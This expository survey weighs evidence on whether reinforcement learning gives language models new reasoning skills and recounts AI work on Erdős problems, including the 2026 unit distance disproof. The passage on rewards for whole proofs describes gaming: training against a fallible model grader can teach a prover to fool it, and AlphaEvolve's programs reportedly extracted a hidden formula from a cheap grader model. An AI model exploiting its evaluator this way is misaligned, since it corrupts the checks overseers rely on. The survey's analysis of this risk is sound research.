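*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a strict definition, under which training expands a model's capability only if the trained model can solve some problem that the base model cannot solve in any number of tries. But a language model normally gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so with unlimited tries it would eventually write any proof. By this standard, RLVR could almost never expand a model's capability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a few hundred tries is a realistic limit.

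The value of training depends on how improbable a solution was beforehand. Raising its probability from 1% to 50% mostly saves computation, but raising it from one in a trillion to 1% makes it possible to find a proof that no one would otherwise have seen.

Results for small numbers of tries cannot settle whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained with reinforcement learning did better with two tries than its base model did with sixteen, and presents this as evidence of new capability. But a base model that solves a problem on 5% of tries will solve it within sixteen tries 56% of the time, while a trained model that solves it on 40% of tries will solve it within two tries 64% of the time. Training that only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve would therefore produce the same pattern.

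Sharpening can still produce something new when a task has many steps. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A base model with 1,024 tries would still have about a 92% chance of finding the five-step solution, so the five-step example doesn't quite show a new ability. With ten steps, far fewer than research proofs have, the base model needs about 170,000 tries on average and the trained model about 35.

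Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, one of them based on Rubik's Cube, and then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The models' success rates on the chains correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse during training because the training algorithm, GRPO, maximizes the average reward, which can rise even while a particular skill declines.

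### Problems on which every answer is wrong

In 2025, Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual in a project named ProRL. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. The losses that Yue and colleagues saw at 256 tries are therefore not inevitable, although their own model got worse as training continued.

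Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, note that ProRL's clearest gains came on puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions, where the base model was weak. They also argue that large, mixed training sets make it hard to tell how a model acquired a new strategy. Their benchmark, DELTA, consists of programming problems of controlled types. One type comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining.

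In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 tries at each. Ordinary GRPO made no progress either, because every attempt in every group failed.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, rewarding a program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward soon stopped helping, and fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. But when they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model succeeded often enough to learn from it. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped, and by the end the model solved nearly every puzzle in the family.

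This is much better evidence of a new skill than a higher pass@1, because the puzzles were new and the base model had failed thousands of times. Success also depended heavily on the rewards people designed. On a harder family of factories, the model never solved a puzzle, even with partial credit. Practice on another family sometimes replaced partial credit, but only if the puzzles were related. Practice at matching colour patterns worked, but practice at reading colours as binary numbers, which was about equally difficult, did not.

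A mathematical conjecture rarely comes with test cases that a partial proof could pass. AlphaProof's simplified variants of a problem serve a similar purpose by giving the prover some successes to learn from.

A stronger model can also help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 tries per problem to find the limit of what each of five models could do. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit and then continued with GRPO. Averaged over the models and three mathematical benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. GRPO made the new reasoning reliable, but that reasoning came from the teacher, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' view better than it fits a claim of discovery.

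### Learning to compose

A model may also learn to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions on strings of letters, which had meaningless names such as `func_16`. One function deletes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds the reversed string to the end. Their order affects the result, so "tihess" becomes "tihessehit" if repeats are deleted first and "tihesehit" if the reverse is added first.

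First, the researchers taught LLaMA-3.1-8B what each function does by training it on its own correct answers. Then they hid the definitions and applied reinforcement learning to problems that used two functions, one inside the other, rewarding only the correct final string. They tested the model on functions that had not appeared in this second stage, nested up to eight deep.

Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions, and from 1% to about 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy close to zero on problems with three or more. When the model was trained on its own correct solutions to two-function problems, without GRPO's comparison of right and wrong answers, its accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%.

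Yuan and colleagues also repeated the comparison with many tries per problem. On easy problems, the gap between the trained and untrained models shrank as the tries increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five functions, the gap grew from 4 points at one try to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that tests on familiar benchmarks show only sharpening because the base models already solve most of those problems within a few hundred tries, leaving little to learn.

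Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting. Afterwards, those errors disappeared, and most of the remaining ones were mistakes in applying a single function. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35%. The model needed earlier practice with the game's basic operations, but its reinforcement learning had not included Countdown.

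Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined which combinations a model learns first in Countdown. After reinforcement learning, the model handled problems with more numbers than it had seen in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures. It learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before unbalanced ones, and continued to struggle with expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

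*Composition-RL* (2026) brings the method closer to ordinary mathematics by making the answer to one problem part of the next. In a made-up example, the first problem asks for the number of primes below 20, which is 8, and the second asks for the sum of that many odd numbers, starting from 1, which is 64. Models trained on such pairs improved on chains of three problems. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 46.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the separate problems. But these are average success rates, so they do not show whether the untrained model could have solved the chains with more tries.

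### Where the experiments disagree

Wang and colleagues got good results on chains after training only on single steps, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that single functions were not enough. He, Li and colleagues (2026) support Yuan's finding in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained models on operations that insert or delete items in data structures. Practice on sequences of operations also improved the single operations, but practice on single operations seldom helped with sequences. The difference was largest on tasks that split into branches and later combine the results. *OMEGA* (2025), which tested a similar idea on mathematics, also found that models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed to combine them.

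Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model applied the same kind of operation several times, which it could probably already do. Yuan and colleagues' model could apply each function separately but mostly did not follow the instruction to nest them, so more practice with single functions did not address its main weakness.

Ma and Anand (2026) disagree most sharply with Yuan and colleagues, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their models wrote programs that transform coloured grids, using 119 basic operations. A model that had seen only single operations before reinforcement learning still scored 0% on programs that needed two after training with GRPO. After the researchers supplied worked examples that combined two operations, GRPO helped the model solve more two-step problems,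 but not more problems with three or four steps. The gain disappeared at 256 or more tries.

Some of Ma and Anand's results are compatible with Yuan and colleagues'. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many two-function problems if it had enough tries, so reinforcement learning had successes to build on, whereas Ma and Anand's model started at zero. But Yuan and colleagues found that training at depth two improved performance at depths three to five, and Ma and Anand found no such improvement.

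Ma and Anand also found that some examples meant to teach composition could be solved with a single operation. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as turning it by 180 degrees. Training on such examples gave almost no improvement on two-step problems, while training on examples that needed two operations gave a large one. A similar case in mathematics would be a problem meant to require two lemmas when one is enough.

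The experiment most relevant to pretraining is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers pretrained a small network on chains of simple symbol-replacement rules, so they knew everything it had seen. During reinforcement learning, the network first became more reliable at the individual rules. It then began to combine several replacements into one step, and kept using the valid shortcuts it had found. It solved problems that the pretrained network seldom solved even with far more tries. Training only on the network's own successes helped at first, but progress then stalled because this method produced many shortcuts that broke the rules.

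The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT operations. Within 16 tries, the trained model could produce valid compressed solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. Unlike the comparison in *KARL*, this gain is hard to explain as a modest rise in reliability. The shortcuts also worked on a pattern the model had never needed during training.

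### New strategies

Combining known steps is different from finding a new approach, and the evidence that RLVR produces new approaches is weak. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a small Qwen model problems in arithmetic modulo 11. In one kind of problem, a person starts with an unknown number, adds 3, adds 1 and ends with 3. Working backward gives 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. Working forward means carrying the unknown as x + 3 and then x + 4, and solving x + 4 = 3.

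Models first trained on only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60% accuracy on longer problems, and those first trained on only backward reasoning levelled off at about 50%. They improved at the method they started with but did not develop the other. A model first trained on both learned through reinforcement learning which one suited each problem, and reached at least 95%. The researchers saw no new strategy in any of the experiments.

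In a similar test in *DELTA*, models learned to write simulations of a ball bouncing in a rotating box and, separately, in a moving one. After training, their success rate on problems that combined features they had practised separately rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a different idea, such as choosing the starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly. *OMEGA* reports the same failure in mathematics.

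*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. This explains most of the results. If the model usually succeeds within a few hundred tries, training makes it faster. If it succeeds very rarely, or can do the parts but not the whole, training can produce solutions that nobody would have obtained by sampling the base model. If it never succeeds and gets no partial credit or help, training has nothing to reinforce.

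### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Another complication in the dispute about pass@k is that a model can get a numerical answer right by luck, and more tries produce more lucky answers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25 on school word problems that models solved less than 5% of the time. On hard AIME problems, they found one for five of six with the base model and four of six with the trained one.

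Checking reasoning is difficult even for people. One solution that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. In a problem about what the 900 residents of a town own, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the errors cancel and it reaches the right answer, 73.

A reward for the final answer would reinforce the whole solution, including any mistakes in it. This may do little harm in a contest, but it matters more in research, because most open problems ask for a proof and often have no final answer to compare. For example, the problem of proving that there are infinitely many twin primes has no numerical answer that a program could check.

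### Rewards for whole proofs

A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem, but the model then has to write formal proofs. Alternatively, a language model can grade proofs written in ordinary prose. DeepSeek used this approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), with a model that both writes and checks proofs.

DeepSeek trains a verifier to find faults in proofs. Because language models often invent faults, a further check, which DeepSeek calls meta-verification, examines whether the reported ones are real. The verifier's judgment supplies the reward for a proof writer, which learns to find and fix problems in its own work before submitting it. Training alternates between the verifier and the proof writer. As the proofs get harder to check, DeepSeek uses more computation for verification and trains the verifier on the results, without human graders. The resulting model did well on competition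 mathematics.

Unlike Lean's kernel, a model grader can accept a false proof. For example, a proof might claim that if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n, because 12 divides n × n and so must divide one of the factors, both of which are n. This resembles a common, valid argument that works only for primes. The number 6 is a counterexample, since 12 divides 36 but not 6. A grader that matches the proof to the familiar pattern will accept it, and training will then make the model more likely to write such proofs.

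A small grading error rate distorts training most on hard problems, and open problems are among the hardest. Suppose a grader accepts every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones. On an easy problem that the model solves half the time, 1,000 attempts yield 500 correct proofs and 25 wrong ones that the grader accepts, so about 95% of the rewards go to correct proofs. On a hard problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts one correct proof and about 50 wrong ones, so about 98% of the rewards train the model to fool the grader.

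Using the same model as writer and grader, or two models that learned from the same text, does not help, because a model that has learned a false rule will both use it and accept it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* argues more generally that as a reward becomes less independent of the model being trained, the measured gains depend more on regularities in the evaluator that the model can exploit. AlphaEvolve's programs did something similar when they learned to make a cheap language model reveal a hidden formula.

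Meta-verification guards against a verifier rejecting a good proof for a fault that isn't there. This protects unusual proofs, which the verifier might otherwise mark down for looking strange. It does less about real faults that the verifier misses.

### Learning to recombine

If these experiments carry over to larger models, reinforcement learning can teach a model to recombine what it already knows. During reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues' model learned to use string functions together, first in pairs and then in longer chains, but learned nothing new about the individual functions. In mathematics, the corresponding skill would be to recognise when one lemma's conclusion is what another needs, and to keep a long argument in order while joining them.

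Such a skill can produce results that appear nowhere in the pretraining data. With 25 functions there are 25⁵, or nearly 10 million, ways to nest five of them, allowing repeats, and the model can work one out even if no text contains it. Published mathematics contains far more than 25 techniques. Most combinations of them are useless, so a prover also has to learn which are worth trying, and rewarding successful proofs is one way to teach it.

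On the scale from retrieval to new concepts, this would help a model apply a known technique to a new problem or join techniques from distant fields, but it does not give the model a new technique. The arithmetic and bouncing-ball experiments suggest that a model seldom finds one this way. However, most of these experiments trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on puzzles for a few hundred or a few thousand steps. It is also unclear when a long enough chain of known steps becomes a new technique. Abdulsalam and colleagues' network combined several rules into one reusable move, and many techniques in mathematics began in the same way.

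## The Erdős problems: solutions found in the literature and new proofs

Language models' best-documented attempts at open problems are on questions from Paul Erdős. Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and often offered prizes of $10 to several thousand dollars for solving them. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. The problems range from minor puzzles that few people have tried to questions that specialists have worked on for decades.

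### What "open" means on Bloom's list

In early 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting these problems because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he put the list on a website without expecting anyone else to use it. He hoped modern techniques would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones.

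The Decoder reports that "open" on this site means only that Bloom personally doesn't know of a solution. He can easily miss one, because the problems are scattered over hundreds of papers, sometimes in ambiguous wording, and a mathematician who solves one may not know that Erdős asked it. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai, for example, answered Problem 1089 in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing it was an Erdős problem. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved, and some of those solutions were years old.

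In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke counted 1,105 problems on the Erdős problems site at the end of October 2025, of which 685 were open. They note that mathematicians had wasted much effort on problems that somebody had already solved.

### October 2025: ten solutions that were already in print

Sawhney had been trying ChatGPT for literature searches. When he gave it one of the open problems, it pointed him to a paper with the solution. He contacted Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to work for OpenAI, and together they found published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11, according to Scientific American.

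Sellke announced the finds in October 2025, describing the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (Fortune, 2025). Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post and, according to Sherwood News, acknowledged that he had misunderstood Sellke's post.

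All ten results are retrieval, the first step on the scale that ends with new concepts. They were still useful, because a keyword search based on Erdős's question would not find a remark like the Bannais', which doesn't mention him. A language model can match the two by their mathematical content.

### Seven hundred problems and thirteen useful answers

A team led by Google DeepMind then worked through the list systematically, as *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes. The team gave 700 problems marked open to Aletheia, a Gemini-based agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary prose. Automatic checking, also in prose, reduced the output to 212 candidate solutions. Human graders reached a verdict on 200 of these, and 27 went on to experts.

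| Verdict on the 200 graded answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a misread version of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the answers that had passed the automatic check were wrong. This is expected when a model grades proofs of problems it can rarely solve.

The 13 useful answers fall into four groups:

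| Outcome | Problem numbers |
|---|---|
| Solution with no known precedent | 652, 1051 |
| Answer to part of the problem, with no known precedent | 654, 1040 |
| Correct proof, but people later found an earlier one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Aletheia identified a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

That makes four apparently new results and nine known ones. The paper's abstract gives five and eight, which matches the count before Feng and colleagues moved Problem 935 to the known group on 5 February 2026.

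*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include both solutions found in existing papers and new proofs. Nobody knows how many of the other 687 problems had a sound statement, or how many correct answers the automatic check discarded.

The new results are modest. Problem 654 is whether n points, no four of them on one circle, must include a point with close to n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that they need not, using a short construction. It placed points at 2ʲ and −2ʲ on the horizontal axis and at 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ on the vertical axis, for a run of exponents of 10 or more. A circle crosses each axis at most twice, so four points on a circle would have to include two from each axis. A standard theorem about crossing chords would then make a power of 2 equal a power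 of 3, which is impossible. Any point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2ʲ and −2ʲ, so it has only half as many different distances to the horizontal axis as there are points on that axis. The same holds with the axes exchanged, so no point has more than about three-quarters of n different distances to the others.

Erdős had suspected that his hope was too optimistic. He had also posed a version that forbids three points on a line, which rules out this construction. Aletheia also attempted that version but got it wrong, so Feng and colleagues counted the problem as only partly solved.

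Problem 652 shows more clearly how a model recombines. It concerns points that have unusually few different distances to the rest of a set. Aletheia's proof takes k such points and draws circles centred on each one through every other point of the set. Every point outside the chosen k then lies on k circles, one for each centre. A published theorem limits how often points can lie on a given number of circles, so there must be many circles, and therefore many distances. The argument from the theorem to the problem is short and belongs at the second step of the scale, applying a known technique to a new problem. Aletheia cited the theorem as a 1992 result by Pach and Sharir, which Feng and colleagues could not find. The actual theorem, from 1998, has different exponents, but the proof still works with them.

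Mistaken problem statements caused as much trouble as mistaken proofs. Problem 75 asks about infinite networks that need uncountably many colours to give linked points different colours. Aletheia solved the problem by citing a known theorem, and another Google model proved a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about. Feng and colleagues then learned from outside experts that Erdős had intended a different problem. Bloom's site had accurately copied the statement from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had left out a limit on the size of the network.

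Feng and colleagues concluded that the 13 problems had stayed open because they were obscure, and not because they were difficult.

### Copying without knowing the source

For four of the 13 problems, Aletheia wrote a correct proof and people later found an earlier solution. Problem 397 is the simplest. Let C(m) be the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of different C values are equal to one another. Aletheia found a rule that gives a new equation for every whole number k from 3 upward. For k = 3 it gives:

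```
C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49)
```

C(50) is exactly 3.96 times C(49), and both 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 equal 5,544. Essentially the same problem had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's IMO team, and one forum commenter called it too easy.

Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs to make sure it had not taken these proofs from the earlier sources while working. But the logs cannot rule out that the proofs were in its training data. Pretraining makes a text more probable without storing a reference to it, so a model can later reproduce a paper's argument with no record of its source. The researchers call this "subconscious plagiarism" and could not tell how often it had happened.

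Feng and colleagues were most suspicious of the proof for Problem 1089, which asks how many points in a high-dimensional space are needed to force a given number of different distances. The Bannais' 1981 paper never appears in Aletheia's reasoning, but its sequel, which has an almost identical title, appears repeatedly. They think it very likely that the proof came from training. They had similar doubts about the stronger version of Problem 75, where the model's argument was essentially that of a 1982 paper it did not cite.

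Aletheia's construction for Problem 935, by contrast, matched an earlier one that it had not copied. After the study appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that Aletheia had used the same construction as a comment he had posted on 20 November 2025. The comment was too recent to be in the model's training data, and the logs showed that Aletheia had not opened the page. However, the construction combines facts that experts know well, and Feng and colleagues rate the argument as a graduate-level exercise.

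Comparing the date of a solution with the end of a model's training data can rule out memorisation only for recent solutions. In August 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI created a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems that were then open, and by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. Epoch AI (2026) points out that the training data of every model tested ended in June or earlier, before any of those solutions existed. No model could have memorised them, but one could still have learned from an old paper that nobody has connected with the problem.

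### How the balance moved in 2026

Tao and others keep a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and they have had to revise it when older sources came to light. Two of the first solutions that looked new were already in the literature.

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2. It made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which he believed to be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. The problem is whether, for any sufficiently sparse set of whole numbers, there is a small set whose pairwise sums include every number in the sparse set. A few hours later another user pointed out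 that the answer follows from a 1977 paper, already found by Aletheia, that Erdős and Donald Newman published before Erdős posed the question.

The other was Problem 397. GPT-5.2 Pro solved it independently of Aletheia, with help from Aristotle, the start-up Harmonic's AI system for writing proofs in Lean. No one connected it with the Chinese test until later.

Barreto and Price then used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a question about divisibility, on 4 January 2026. Aristotle checked the proof, and this time nobody found an earlier one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

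Problem 1196 was a bigger step. It concerns primitive sets, collections of whole numbers such as {2, 5, 9, 21} in which no number divides another. People had worked on it for 60 years, and Physics World reports that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. He usually had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each proposed solution, and repeated this until the solution seemed sound. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to judge the result, so he relied on Barreto to find mathematicians who could. He and Barreto published the proof in May with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and others.

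The overall numbers moved in the same direction. In October 2025 all ten of the announced solutions were retrievals. By early 2026, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the solved column, mostly by finding papers, and at least two by original proofs. Jiang and colleagues summarise the record up to 30 June 2026:

| Type of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
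| AI alone | 57 |
| AI solution, with earlier literature found afterwards | 24 |
| AI solution that builds on known literature | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |

These figures add up to 234, but the number of solved problems on Bloom's site rose by only about 145, from about 420 at the end of October 2025 to 565 in August 2026. Many of the 234 must therefore be partial results, repeated entries or new proofs of problems already solved. The number of open problems fell only from 685 to 652 over that period because Bloom kept adding to the list.

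Better models explain part of the shift from finding existing solutions to proving new results. Another likely reason is that the number of forgotten solutions was limited, and searches had already found many of them. The count in the first row of the table could also fall, because someone may still find an earlier source for a result listed as "AI alone".

Bloom was surprised that most of the new results in early 2026 came from hobbyists and students using public models rather than from companies with stronger internal ones. He also complained about papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI had written and checked but no person had read. AlphaProof Nexus avoided the checking problem by writing its nine solutions in Lean.

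### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. This was the first famous problem to be resolved. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

A grid has more pairs of points at unit distance if a longer distance counts as the unit. In a 100×100 grid, 19,800 pairs are at distance 1, but 56,248 are at distance 5. Most points have 12 others at distance 5. Four lie along the same row or column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns all those distances into 1.

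By choosing the distance well, Erdős got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the count grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no construction could do much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

The best known upper limit was much higher. Erdős noted that two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, which limits the number of pairs to about n^1.5. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this to about n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has lowered the exponent since. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, and some had proved that it holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

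On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that δ can be about 0.014.

### From the grid to larger number systems

The construction starts from a connection between the grid and factorization. The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each one corresponds to a grid point, and its distance from the origin is √(a² + b²). Some ordinary primes can be factorized further in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). This gives three essentially different numbers at distance 5 from the origin:

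```
(2 + i)(2 + i) = 3 + 4i
(2 + i)(2 − i) = 5
(2 − i)(2 − i) = 3 − 4i
```

Turning each of them by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives the 12 neighbours at distance 5. The next prime that splits is 13, and distance 5 × 13 = 65 gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 neighbours. Each further prime that splits triples the number of neighbours but multiplies the distance by a larger prime than the last, and the grid has to grow to match. The number of points therefore grows faster and faster compared with the number of neighbours, which is why Erdős's advantage fades.

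OpenAI's model instead used larger number systems called number fields. A whole number in a field of degree d is built from d ordinary whole numbers. The Gaussian integers, for example, have degree 2. In a field of higher degree, a small prime can split into many factors, which gives more ways to build numbers of length 1 without using larger primes.

As a made-up example, suppose that each extra degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours of each point by 1.1. At degree 100 there are n = 10³⁰⁰ points with about 13,800 neighbours each, which is about n^0.0138. At degree 200 both numbers are squared, so the exponent is still 0.0138. It stays the same at every degree, whereas the conjecture requires it to approach zero as n grows.

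The hard part is keeping the first factor at 1,000. In most families of number fields it grows with the degree, because the whole numbers of the field become more thinly spread. Number theorists measure this spread with the root discriminant. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain that a larger root discriminant means fewer unit distances, so the proof needs fields of ever higher degree whose root discriminant stays below a fixed limit. Class field towers supply such fields. Each field in a tower is an extension of the one before, made by a standard procedure. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that some towers never end, and the root discriminant stays bounded throughout the tower.

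The new construction beats the old one only for enormous sets. Erdős's exponent, 1 + C/log log n, falls so slowly that with C = 1 it would stay above 1.014 until n had more than 10³⁰ digits. A program such as AlphaEvolve, which improves examples by scoring them, would never reach point sets of that size. The counterexample required a proof about infinitely many fields at once.

### Who did what

OpenAI chose the problem as one of a collection of Erdős problems for testing the model. It did not say in its announcement how many of the others the model had failed to solve. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and the proof lists no human author. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. It released only an abridged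 version of the model's reasoning.

Sellke and Sawhney, who had searched the literature with GPT-5 the previous autumn, checked the proof first. OpenAI then showed it to outside mathematicians, and nine of them, including Noga Alon, Bloom, Sawin and Timothy Gowers, wrote a companion paper with a shorter and slightly more general version of the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later Lean formalization of 14,831 lines that assumes only two results without proof, both from the theory of Golod and Shafarevich. A second, independent formalization of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two.

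Unconscious copying is much less likely for this problem than for the obscure ones. Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the question, so a published counterexample would almost certainly have been noticed. Specialists in number theory, who could judge what was new, also helped write the companion paper.

### How original the proof is

The proof belongs at the third step of the scale, joining techniques from distant fields. Number theorists knew class field towers well but were surprised that the towers had any bearing on distances in the plane. The connection was not entirely new, since Erdős's own grid can be described with Gaussian integers, and a number theorist would naturally think of moving from those to other number fields. But nobody had made that work, and doing so required a theory that most geometers would not know.

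Specialists agreed more about the result's importance than about its inventiveness. Gowers wrote that he would without hesitation have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. The number theorist Arul Shankar credited AI models with "original ingenious ideas" and the ability to carry them out. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto calls it the first autonomously produced AI result that he found exciting in itself.

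Others stressed how much was already known. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming." Several experts OpenAI consulted noted that a proof of the conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that apply to other problems. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the companion paper's authors, thinks AI has an advantage because it can try all the known methods and also keep going longer in difficult territory without being overwhelmed.

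Tsimerman's explanation fits a model that has learned to search and combine well. OpenAI has not said how much of that skill came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

### What it led to

Bloom's answer to whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem was "a moderated yes". He thought it showed that number theory, including very deep number theory, has more to offer such questions than people had suspected.

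Mathematicians followed it up within days. Sawin made the exponent explicit, at 1.014114, and on 21 May somebody asked on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for researchers, what the true exponent is. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) continued the search for better lower bounds in June. The true exponent is still known only to lie between 1.014 and 4/3. The revived interest also prompted Steven Senger to publish *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), an attempt to lower the upper bound that he had worked on mainly between 2015 and 2021 before getting stuck. He assumes that n^(4/3) is the right answer and tries to derive a contradiction.

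The most important consequence so far concerns another conjecture of Erdős, made with Szemerédi, that every large set of numbers has either many different pairwise sums or many different pairwise products. The whole numbers from 1 to 10, for example, have 19 different sums and 42 different products, while the first ten powers of 2 have 55 sums and 19 products. Using techniques related to the model's, Bloom and three other mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows. The version for whole numbers was still open in August 2026.

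## OpenAI's 2026 results: Navier–Stokes and the October release

At the end of August 2026, OpenAI began training an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. In September the company had about 10,000 copies of the model work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluids that carries a $1 million prize. In October it published papers on 372 problems, most of which a single copy had worked on from a single prompt.

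### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, such as water, they are:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f
∇·u = 0
```

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an external force such as gravity. The first line is Newton's second law. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The second line means that the fluid cannot be squeezed into a smaller volume.

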